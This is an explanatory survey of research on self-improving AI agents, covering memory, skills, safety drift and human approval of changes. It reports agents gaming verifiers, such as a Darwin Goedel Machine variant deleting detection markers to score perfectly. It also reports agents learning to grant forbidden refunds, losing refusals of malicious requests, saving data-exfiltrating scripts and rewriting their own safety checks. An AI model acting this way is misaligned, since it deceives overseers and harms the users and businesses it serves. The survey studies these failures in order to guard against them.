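Agents can also lose their gains. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on held-out tasks before any learning and after each of five updates. The agents traded in a simulated market modelled partly on real price records. Their score was the percentage return on the account, minus penalties for breaking trading limits.

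To test transfer, Lin and colleagues gave the agent five practice tasks with the same market pattern, such as a steady trend. To test retention, they gave it two tasks with one pattern and then three with unrelated patterns. To test whether it could revise an outdated rule, they gave it three tasks in which a rule held and then two in which the opposite held.

They compared ten configurations: an agent that stored nothing, one that kept its recent history in the context, three that stored lessons and five that edited skills. All figures except the token counts are in points relative to the agent that stored nothing:

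| Method | Similar new tasks | Changed new tasks | Extra loss of earlier gains | Revision after two updates | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Recent history | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.69 | 0.02 | 142 |
| Reflection | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.33 | 36 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | 0.72 | 36 |
| Consolidated Memory | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.18 | 35 |
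| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 70 |
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 121 |
| SkillX | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 | 0.19 | 51 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.48 | 0.23 | 64 |
| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 62 |

SkillOpt and SkillGrad helped on new tasks that resembled the practice tasks but hurt when the information arrived in a different form or the other traders behaved differently. SkillBoost transferred best, but it comes from the same research group, so an independent test would be useful. Its overall gain was 46% larger than SkillOpt's, and it used 2.4 times as many extra tokens. Keeping recent history used the most tokens and had no overall benefit.

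To measure retention, Lin and colleagues compared the score after the second update, *Y*₂, with the score on the same task after three unrelated updates, *Y*₅:

$$L = \max(0,\; Y_2 - Y_5)$$

The agent that stored nothing scored lower in 23.6% of cases, even though it had nothing to forget, because the model does not act the same way every time. Without that comparison, this ordinary variation would have looked like forgetting. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its average drop in those cases was 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the agent that stored nothing. An average over all cases can hide a few large losses like these.

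None of the methods reliably revised outdated rules. Single-Evidence Memory has the highest figure in the table, but it started 0.63 points below the agent that stored nothing and ended only 0.09 above it. SkillBoost improved after the first contrary example but lost most of that improvement after the second. None of the revision effects was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

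A test that protects earlier gains can also block a necessary revision. In one case, SkillBoost rejected a new set of trading instructions that scored 12.1 points higher on a task under the new rule but did worse on an earlier task. It rejected the set for regressing on too many of the validation tasks. Choosing by the best average score would have led to instructions that did 8.9 points worse under the new rule.

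The results above come from one kind of work and only five updates. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied retention in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, using database queries, requests to software tools and simulated science experiments. Agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash learned from 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of another. GEPA raised the score on each kind by an average of 6.2 points by the end of practice on that kind. Learning other kinds lowered the score by 4.3 points, counting both lost gains and worse performance on tasks the agents had not yet seen. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9.

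One pair of tasks shows how the losses happen. In the first, users' requests to software tools lacked a necessary detail, and the agent had to ask for it. In the second, the requests were complete, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. After practising on incomplete requests, GEPA's agent asked for missing details 29.8% of the time, up from about 5%, and scored 15.5 points higher on those requests. After it then practised on complete requests, it asked for missing details only 11.2% of the time, and the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

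ReasoningBank kept its earlier lessons, but its gain on incomplete requests fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. More than half the time, it now retrieved a lesson from the opposite kind of request. The two kinds are worded so similarly that no threshold on embedding similarity can separate them.

An agent could follow both lessons if it stored "ask when a detail is missing, otherwise act". In one series with three very different subjects, GEPA added new sections to its instructions, kept the old ones word for word and lost none of its earlier gains. In another series, it compressed seven sections about databases into one, and the gain from one of the databases disappeared.

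### Agents that copy their own mistakes

Stored mistakes can multiply when an agent learns by example. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that save whole attempts and retrieve similar ones as examples for later tasks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored attempt was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake and store it again when the new attempt is saved.

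Xiong and colleagues compared rules for deciding what to save. Their agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini, wrote queries about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on networks:

| Attempts the agent adds to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
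| Those that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing. To measure the damage from copied errors, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its own past outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. The advantage of the corrected examples grew over time when the agent had saved everything, or everything that a model approved, so the errors were accumulating. With the strict check, the advantage shrank and eventually disappeared.

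Deleting bad examples helps only if the agent can identify them. One rule deleted any attempt that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. With the strict check, this rule raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With a model as the judge, it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because it often deleted good examples. Deleting attempts that the agent seldom retrieved was safer. It shrank every memory by more than half and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points.

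GPT-4o mini is an old model, but later work points to the same problem. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that graded its own stored attempts answered 54.0% of database questions correctly, compared with 52.4% with no memory. Correcting for its generous grades raised the score to 56.9%, even without access to the right answers.

### What a fair test needs

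A test of stored lessons needs fresh tasks for the final measurement, as does a search for better code. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), for example, uses its test tasks only for scoring. Validation scores are no substitute, since in the trading experiments they agreed with held-out scores only about 56% of the time.

The test also needs the same model without memory as a baseline. *MemDelta* (2026) recommends adding an agent that receives randomly chosen notes. If that agent does equally well, the gain does not come from finding the right notes. Seemingly minor details can matter as much as the method. In one experiment, swapping only the embedding model changed the score by 6.2 points.

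Learning uses computing power, so the baseline should get the same amount, which it could use for longer reasoning or more attempts. SkillBoost used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the agent that stored nothing, so the trading results do not show which agent would do better with equal budgets. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found only four self-evolution benchmarks that compare learning agents with a baseline on an equal budget. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) presents its own results as descriptive because they lack equal budgets and repeated runs.

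One run of each agent is rarely enough to show whether a memory helps. In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), agents with a memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 15 to 21 that the baseline solved. But when the baseline was run twice, each run solved about 18 tasks that the other failed. An agent can therefore solve many tasks that the baseline failed even if its memory has no effect. If two agents each pass half their attempts at random, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points after 100 attempts each. Reducing that to 1 point takes 5,000 attempts each.

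Repeating a run under identical conditions can still give a misleading result. Lin and colleagues tested one set of SkillBoost's stored skills 50 times on each of two tasks. The agent using these skills beat the agent that stored nothing in 43 runs on a task like those it had practised, but did worse in 48 runs on a changed task. Tests should therefore vary the conditions that will vary in use, such as a website's layout or the model that reads the notes.

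They should also vary the order of the practice tasks. When Lin and colleagues presented the same five examples in three orders, SkillOpt gained 5.6 points in the original order, lost 3.9 in the reverse order and gained 0.9 in a shuffled one. In the same three orders, SkillBoost lost 0.2 points, gained 5.9 and gained 0.6. Testing only one order could have made either method look much better than the other.

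## Changes nobody intended

An agent can score higher on held-out tasks while getting worse at something those tasks don't measure. For example, a coding agent may fix more bugs but no longer refuse to write malicious software. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, which is learning that takes an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results. It can happen without an attacker. They looked for it in retraining, memory, tools and workflows (the sequences of steps that the control code sets).

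### Retraining on self-made data

In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. The training rewards correct code, which does nothing to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way, based on Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion weights, and a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had trained on planning tasks it created itself. All five behaved less safely after training, even where the self-made data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual in two of the smaller models, which the researchers tracked over 200 training steps.

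Similarly, an agent that trained itself to operate a computer began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it stopped avoiding phishing websites. Shao and colleagues tried to repair one Absolute Zero model with a short round of safety training, but its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself.

### Memory that favours action

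Memory can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its weights are frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spend three rounds on ordinary bug repairs and distill strategies from them. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4% before the repairs to 54.4% with the strategies in its context, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9%, which recovered just over a quarter of the loss.

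*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks. With ReasoningBank, the share of harmful browser requests carried out rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length brought the rates back to 38% and 17%, so longer context was not the cause. Because this comparison removed the memories altogether, it does not show whether irrelevant memories would have done the same damage. The result can therefore be consistent with the earlier finding that agents hardly depend on what their lessons say.

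Most of the stored experience described how to carry on and finish a task, and hardly any described when to stop. Retrieving more entries made the agent less safe, even though each entry was harmless. Part of the decline in safety came from greater competence. In the household tasks, 18–39% of the changes from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, came from memories that corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete harmful requests it would previously have failed to carry out. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store refusals of harmful tasks as well, the agents became safer but began to refuse harmless requests.

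### How one refund becomes a habit

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions along with customers' ratings. It ran on Qwen2.5-72B for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds they tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

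Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks for a refund after 75. In an agent that writes lessons, the improvement loop could go like this:

1. Attempt: the agent grants the refund, which the shop's policy forbids.
2. Judge: the customer gives five stars, so the software records a success.
3. Diagnose: the agent compares this conversation with others and concludes that the refund earned the rating.
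4. Write a change: it drafts the note "Offering a refund early leads to high ratings."
5. Approve and keep: the software saves the note because it came from a successful conversation.

The fault entered the agent's learning at step 2, when the verifier did not count the refund as a mistake. If it had, the mistake would not have gone beyond that one refund. The rating measured how the customer felt, and nothing checked whether the shop allowed the refund. The agent's diagnosis was correct, since refunds do please customers. Reviewing the note for accuracy at step 5 would therefore not have stopped the fault, but comparing the note with the refund policy would have.

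The shop would not see the problem in its satisfaction scores, because they would go up. It would need to check its refunds against the order dates. It might then find that refunds after the 30-day limit had risen from 2 a week to 60 while the average rating climbed from 4.2 to 4.5. A dated history of the agent's memory could show which note was added just before late refunds rose, and which conversation it came from.

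The problem also occurs in tasks other than refunds and in other models. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, service, medicine and finance in which a bad action had earned good feedback. Given these histories, seven leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. None did so without the history. A reminder to treat memories only as reference lowered the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote these histories to mislead, the figures don't show how often an agent would build up such a history on its own.

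Something similar seems to have happened at a real company. The website Future Humanism describes a case identified by IBM, in which a customer talked a service agent into an improper refund and then left a positive public review. The agent then began granting more refunds outside the company's policy. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* attributes the story to Barbara Booth of CNBC. These accounts are second-hand, so they are weak evidence about how the agent's behavior changed.

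### Unsafe tools and workflows

An agent that saves its own tools also saves any security flaws in them. In one test, agents first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive of files, and could write a tool for it. They then did a similar job that carried a risk. For example, the archive might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the system. Across 25 such pairs of jobs and eight models, agents handled the second job unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of these cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. These results show that a flaw an agent wrote once could return in later work, but not that agents became less careful with experience.

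Agents were even worse at rejecting bad tools from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. Telling it to assess each project's safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%. They also proposed scanning new tools for flaws and having a model check them again before each reuse, but did not test this.

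A search method called AFlow was used to improve the workflow with which Qwen2.5-72B solved short programming problems. The best workflow it found made three separate attempts and then had a model choose among them. This looked harmless, but the refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The model tended to choose the most detailed answer, and a working malicious program has more detail than a harmless imitation. Adding an instruction to consider safety when choosing raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

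A workflow can also lose a check, as when agents in experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues began to skip database queries.

### False content that stays in memory

If an agent stores nothing, a false statement on a web page can mislead it only until the context ends. An agent with a memory may save the statement as a note and read it again in later tasks, perhaps with no sign of where it came from. The statement may be an honest mistake, or someone may have planted it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store something from authority to act on it. An agent may have good reason to save a customer's message, but saving it does not authorize the agent to follow instructions in it a month later.

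*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories that mixed correct entries with subtly misleading ones, such as medical advice without an important warning. On subjects such as health, finance and customer service, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers 76.9% of the time in the first round. Safety instructions reduced this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting the memory reduced it to 20.4%. When the misleading entries were records of how the agent had supposedly done earlier jobs, the rate fell only from 77.1% to 74.7% with instructions and to 69.5% with the tool. A wrong fact is probably easier to recognise than a missing precaution in a routine that seems to have worked.

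*Practice Makes Unsafe* tracked bad routines in software that people use: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. In one example, a user has the agent write a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and asks it to save this as the standard set-up. When someone in a new session asks only for the standard set-up, the agent writes the same script again.

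*Practice Makes Unsafe* tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Each learned from nine harmful and nine harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session, carrying over only its saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Twelve of those 15 also completed more of the new tasks than the same agent did without learning, so a developer who looked only at task completion would have preferred them.

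On average, 13.1% of the new tasks led to harm. The average fell to 1.5% when harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones during learning. This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, because they tested whether agents would carry out harmful requests, while the new tasks here were all harmless. Harmless experience can make an agent more willing to carry out a harmful request without making it cause harm when nobody asks it to.

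### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The most direct comparison of safeguards also comes from *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Its own method, SafeEvolve, has a model examine each new skill together with a record of the skill's origin and revisions. Another component may delete or narrow the unsafe parts but may not add anything. The software later retires skills that keep appearing in harmful runs. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless tasks, and it can set a doubtful skill aside without deleting it. The results below are for OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods:

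| Safeguard | New tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | New tasks that led to harm | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a set of security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper, with a separate watcher | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

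Each row covers 150 new tasks, so SafeEvolve had six harmful outcomes and SecureClaw seven, but SafeEvolve completed 29 fewer tasks. On these figures, ordinary security rules offer the better trade-off between safety and completed tasks. Far fewer unsafe skills came back into use with SafeEvolve, however, and that advantage might matter more over a longer period. Much of the drop in completed tasks came from retiring skills. Without that step, SafeEvolve completed 60.7% of the tasks, with eight harmful outcomes instead of six.

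Regression tests, like those Cursor runs on each new version of Composer, check that a change has not made anything worse. To cover safety, they should include both requests the agent should refuse and harmless requests that resemble them, because stored refusals can make an agent refuse too much. Ten queries every ten rounds were enough to reveal the change in the simulated refund agent. But such tests can catch only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include, and an agent may learn to pass them without behaving well, which is another way of gaming its verifier.

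Versioning saves a copy of the agent before each change so that a developer can restore it. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier method for undoing changes, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid a system's changes to itself as needed to keep its long-term reward accelerating. But a rule like this relies on the same measure that the system is trying to improve, so with customer ratings as the reward, it would have kept the refund habit.

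Developers can also prevent an agent from changing some parts of itself, such as its permissions and safety tests. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a safety check is part of the code an agent may rewrite, the agent can change the check while searching for a better score. The argument is based mostly on how such systems are designed, although *EURISKO*'s heuristic that claimed credit for other heuristics gives it some support. A safeguard that the agent can't change must still cover the route by which changes arrive. In tests of Hermes, the security scanner blocked only one of 40 attacks that came through the agent's own updates.

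### Reading and undoing written changes

Written changes are easier to read and undo than changes to the weights, and Lin and colleagues also count this as a security advantage. For an agent with a few dozen notes, reading them all is a good safeguard. Some products also ask users to approve written changes.

Reading the lessons works much less well when there are thousands of them. An agent that does 200 tasks a day and writes three lessons after each produces 600 a day, which would take five hours to read at 30 seconds each. A careful reader could also miss the danger. In the OpenClaw tests without safeguards, a model rated the unsafe skills 3.9 out of 5 for how legitimate their harmful steps would look to a reviewer. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, no single entry was harmful.

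Undoing a change also gets harder with time. Chen and colleagues point out that an attack needs only one successful path, but a recovery has to deal with every place where the bad influence could become active again. They found little evidence on whether current methods can repair everything an agent has derived from a bad entry, or whether the repair lasts once the agent resumes learning. Suppose the shop finds the refund note after three months. By then the agent may have saved hundreds of conversations where it granted forbidden refunds and got five stars. If the shop deletes only the note, the agent could learn the same rule again from those conversations. Restoring the memory from before the first bad refund would remove the conversations, but also everything useful the agent had learned since.

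## How much of the loop runs without people

If someone at the shop had read each note before its agent used it, the refund rule might not have lasted a day. But many agents now save notes without anyone reading them first. Checking whether a person, a fixed rule or the agent performs each step of the improvement loop is more informative than placing such systems on a single five-level scale of autonomy, as *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* does.

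### Who performs each step

In the payment example, an automatic test checked the result against a fixed rule, the user approved the lesson, and the agent did the rest. Four of the five steps therefore ran without a person, but somebody had written the test.

People do some of the work before the loop starts, which makes it easy to overlook. In GitHub Next's *Autoloop*, a research prototype, a person describes a goal and a way to measure progress towards it, and an agent then makes repeated attempts. The person has already decided what will count as success in every round, though they may have nothing to do for the next hundred.

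An agent can attempt work on its own and still need people to judge it, because judging takes information about what people wanted as well as skill. Better models have more skill, but the agent may have no way to look up that information. For example, a service agent can answer 500 customers a day unaided, but it cannot tell from their conversations whether the shop wanted it to grant late refunds. The shop has to supply a policy, a test or a person who knows.

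### Four systems in use in late 2026

Claude Code saves notes by default when it runs on a user's own computer. According to Anthropic, the notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections and confirmed approaches, facts about the project that aren't in its code, and where to find outside information. Claude decides what to save without asking the user first. A message such as "Saved 2 memories" appears, and the user can edit or delete the notes later.

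The instructions in CLAUDE.md get more protection. One command has Claude search them for outdated or contradictory lines and propose corrections, but Claude doesn't change the files until the user asks. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* points out that users of Claude Code and Codex also have to decide what is worth saving as a skill, ask for it and review it.

Hermes, an open-source agent, writes skills without being asked. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, it has instructions to save procedures for reuse, typically after it has worked out how to do a long task, found a way past errors or been corrected. About every ten turns, a background review also looks for lessons to save. By default, neither the agent nor the review needs approval to write skills, and the review can edit skills that the user wrote by hand. Users can turn on a setting that holds each change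 until they approve it, which Nous Research suggests for secure environments and for small models that misjudge what they have learned.

By default, Nous Research's *Curator* then applies a fixed rule that marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30. The rule applies to skills that the background review created, unless the user has protected them or a scheduled job needs them. *Curator* counts how often a skill enters a conversation, not whether the task then succeeded, so it keeps a bad skill that the agent opens every day and archives a good one used only for the annual tax return. The user can restore archived skills.

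Replit, whose agent builds apps from plain descriptions, uses agents to revise that agent for all its customers. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. Software groups the records of users' sessions by what went wrong.
2. Engineers choose which problems are worth pursuing.
3. An agent reads the affected sessions, forms a hypothesis and drafts a change.
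4. The system tests the change on Replit's benchmark, where one agent builds an app from written requirements and another tries it out. It also considers results from real users.
5. The system recommends releasing, revising or dropping the change, and engineers decide.

In one case, the grouping revealed a small but growing number of sessions in which new project setup was silently failing. The system proposed a fix, added a test for the problem and checked that ordinary cases still worked. Engineers approved the change and released it the same day.

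Replit's head, Amjad Masad, describes a process that depends less on people in remarks quoted in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*. Every night, he says, an agent examines the day's sessions, writes changes to the prompts and puts them into a trial with real users. "That's autonomous now," he says. Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) supports the more cautious account, in which people choose the hypotheses and approve launches. Masad may have been describing a different period, or only the steps up to the trial, with engineers still deciding on the full release.

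Salesforce sells a platform on which companies run their own service agents. *Toward Self-Improving Agents* (Salesforce, 2026) describes a loop that finds failures in a company's records, tests possible corrections in simulation and keeps those that help. Each company can require a person's approval at any stage or let the loop run without approval. Salesforce is still testing such loops internally and with selected customers.

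In all four systems, agents attempt the work, diagnose failures and write changes. The systems differ more in who judges and who approves:

| System | What it stores | What triggers a change | Who judges the outcome | Who approves the change | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's notes | Preferences, corrections, project facts | Claude finds something worth keeping | Often the user, by correcting or confirming | Nobody in advance | None reported |
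| Hermes | Skills and short memories | A long task, an error it got past, a correction or a periodic review | The agent or the user | Nobody by default, or the user | None reported |
| Replit Agent | Changes to prompts, tools and control code | Recurring failures in users' sessions | A benchmark and users' behaviour | Engineers | Recovery after one fix, without figures |
| Salesforce's loop | Instructions, tool settings, workflows and tests | Failures in a company's records | Simulations and measures the company chooses | A person or the loop, as the company prefers | None reported for its own product |

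### What users and companies report

Agent makers describe the benefits with confidence. Hermes "gets more capable the longer it runs", according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. In Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), the description of a talk by Replit's head of AI mentions "compounding overnight gains". Neither claim comes with a figure. Salesforce opens its case with a hypothetical example in which two teams release the same agent and one team is far ahead after three months.

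Salesforce also relays the delivery company DoorDash's own figures on its use of models to label food. An automatic evaluator reportedly improved the accuracy of the labels by about 20% over typical human reviewers, and feeding its evaluations back into the system reportedly made development ten times as fast. According to ZenML, the start-up RELAI reports a 10% improvement from its method for learning from production records, but it measured this on its own benchmark for support agents.

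CodeCut ran an independent test of Hermes with a small open model on a laptop. It gave the agent a script meant to train a statistical model, which crashed on untidy data. Hermes repaired the script in 14 tool calls and saved a procedure for cleaning data, although the request hadn't mentioned skills. CodeCut didn't report whether the procedure helped on a later task. The repaired script printed an accuracy of 100%, but the original script tested the model on its training data. If Hermes kept that part, the score is little evidence of how well the model would perform on new data.

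Pawel Jozefiak built a personal agent in October 2025 and has written about using it daily. In his *I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent* (2026), the agent improves because the software saves his short corrections, such as "Use plain text here", for later sessions. He says that at first he ended every request with a paragraph about tone, format and where to put the result, and that over time he no longer needed it. This is believable, but he gives no before-and-after figures and sells a kit for building the same thing. The loop takes no extra effort from him, but it still depends on him to notice each mistake.

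None of these accounts compares similar users with the learning switched on and off. Cursor compared versions of its retrained model among real users and found modest gains. This is better evidence than the accounts above, though it also comes from the product's maker. So there is still little independent evidence that deployed agents improve through their own notes and skills, and the weak transfer in controlled tests is a reason not to assume that they do.

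### Why people keep the approval step

A mistake in a shared agent reaches everyone who uses it. Suppose 2% of proposed changes are harmful, a reviewer catches half of them, and each harmful change costs every user 10 cents' worth of time before someone notices. With *N* users, reviewing one change saves on average

$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times 10 \times N = 0.1N \text{ cents}$$

If the review saves a tenth of a cent per user and takes 50 dollars' worth of an engineer's time, it pays for itself above 50,000 users. With a million users, it saves 1,000 dollars. This may be part of why Claude Code and Hermes save one person's notes without approval, while Replit's engineers approve changes for all customers. An agent that can do serious damage, such as one that makes payments, may need a reviewer even if it has only one user.

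A company could limit the spread by letting the agent learn separately for each customer. But *how to train your gpt wrapper* points out that several customers would then run into the same preventable mistake, while with shared learning one customer's odd feedback could make the agent worse for everyone. One compromise is a trial with a small share of users. In the example, a trial with 20,000 of the million users would put only 20 dollars at risk by the same measure, so it could make sense to skip the review before the trial and keep it before the full release.

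Weak verifiers are another reason for caution. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code that passed its tests. Tests with real users can also be hard to interpret. If Replit's agent starts working for longer, it may be doing more for the user or it may be stuck. If its costs fall, it may have become more efficient or stopped doing something useful. Replit has also seen changes do well on its benchmark and then make things worse for users.

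An agent may also damage the check. Salesforce recounts an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine that aimed to raise a score for not making things up. One variant stopped recording the markers that the scoring software used to detect invented content, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem. A rule that automatically kept the highest scorer would have kept this variant, but a person reading the edit would have had a good chance of noticing the missing records.

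A person also has to be responsible for the result, because a company can't hold an agent responsible if a revised version gives thousands of customers wrong advice. ZenML describes a launch decision at Replit as working out how far any damage could spread, accepting the risk and taking charge of the release. In regulated work such as lending, a company may also need to show an auditor what changed, when it changed and who approved it.

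A good record of changes can meet part of that need without prior approval. Hermes logs whether the user, the agent or the background review made each change to a skill, along with the files before and after, and the user can undo a single entry. But a change still goes through if logging fails, and with the default settings the oldest entries may be lost when the log gets too large. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, but an auditor would probably want a log that cannot lose entries.

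### The case for letting the loop run

Boris Tane, who spent most of a decade building software monitoring tools, thinks people have become the bottleneck in improving software. In *Self-improving software is inevitable* (2026), he argues that agents now write most software, and that this software produces a constant stream of error records, complaints and usage data. But people still read this data, decide what matters and pass it to the agents by hand. A problem that an agent could fix in minutes therefore remains until someone notices it.

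Salesforce similarly considers manual approval workable for one or two agents but not for 10 to 100. If a company has 40 agents and each proposes five changes a day, ten-minute reviews would take more than 33 hours a day, or the full working time of four people. Reviewers under that pressure may start to approve changes without reading them, and the reviews would then catch very little.

Some companies have removed people from much of the process. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that turn a fault alert into a proposed code change without routine human help, but don't decide whether to accept it. PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use products, wrote in September 2026 that some of its monitoring agents correct their own instructions.

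Replit goes further with a separate product that looks after customers' published apps. According to *Replit Monitoring Agent* (Cortright, 2026), the agent can investigate a fault, write and check a repair, release it and only then tell the owner. This isn't self-improvement, because the agent changes the customer's app and not itself, but it shows where a company is willing to release changes without prior approval. The setting is favourable because the app is already broken, and a health check can quickly show whether it responds again. But the health check would miss a repair that got the app running and made it charge customers twice.

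The two sides disagree mostly about whether automatic checks can catch what a reviewer would catch, and a company can measure this. It would keep its reviewers for a while and count the changes that passed every automatic check but that the reviewers rejected for good reason. If there are none among *n* changes, the highest true rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

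After 300 such changes, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the changes passing its checks deserve rejection. This assumes that the reviewers read carefully and that later changes resemble the earlier ones. For example, reviewing only edits to reply templates doesn't show how often edits to payment rules deserve rejection.

Routine human approval seems to add little when changes are narrow and easy to undo and the checks have a record like this. People would still have to choose what the checks measure and look at a sample of the accepted changes. For example, engineers had to notice for themselves that Composer was drifting towards asking questions instead of editing code.

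### What runs today and what remains in the laboratory

Routine today:

- Agents save notes from their own sessions and load them in later ones, often without prior approval. Salesforce also regards learning what to remember and retrieve as ready for ordinary use.
- Some agents, such as Hermes, write their own skills, and fixed rules archive the ones they stop using.

Working in limited settings:

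- Agents find recurring failures in a shared product and draft changes to it, while engineers choose the problems and approve the releases.
- Cursor retrains a model on users' reactions several times a day, with an enormous number of users to learn from.
- Replit's monitoring agent releases repairs to customers' apps before telling the owner.
- Software sends each task to a version of the agent built for that kind of work. Salesforce considers the research strong but the experience in real use still short.

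Shown only in research:

- Agents rewrite their own control code, and a benchmark score decides which versions survive.
- Agents edit the procedure that produces their next changes, as in *Hyperagents*.
- A model writes its own training material and learns from the results to write better material, as SEAL did with short passages and known answers.

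## Whether improvement feeds on itself

Letting an agent edit its own improver has so far produced only modest gains. The clearest signs that AI is speeding up its own progress come from a much larger loop, in which AI companies use their current models to write the code and run the experiments behind their next ones. If the next models are better at this work, the ones after them may arrive sooner.

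### Three different claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system gets better at improving itself. Here, the system is a whole company, including its models, staff and computers. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, point out that some people use the term for any feedback in which models help build better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for progress that needs no people. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement began years ago or hasn't started.

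It helps to separate three claims:

- **AI helps to build AI.** Models do some of the work that goes into their successors.
- **The help speeds up progress.** Models improve faster than they would have without it.
- **The speed-up sustains itself.** Progress would keep accelerating even if the company hired nobody and bought no more computing power.

Evidence for one of these claims may be only weak evidence for the next. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers, but this alone has not made progress accelerate without limit.

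*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" instead of the disputed term. It shows that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow even if AI did all the research, because progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

### A small closed loop

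AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is a simple case of a model helping to build its successor. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and AlphaEvolve builds on the versions that score best.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini, has helped speed up Gemini's own training. It made one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, 23% faster on average. The kernel multiplies large tables of numbers during training, and the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning work to Google's computers that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

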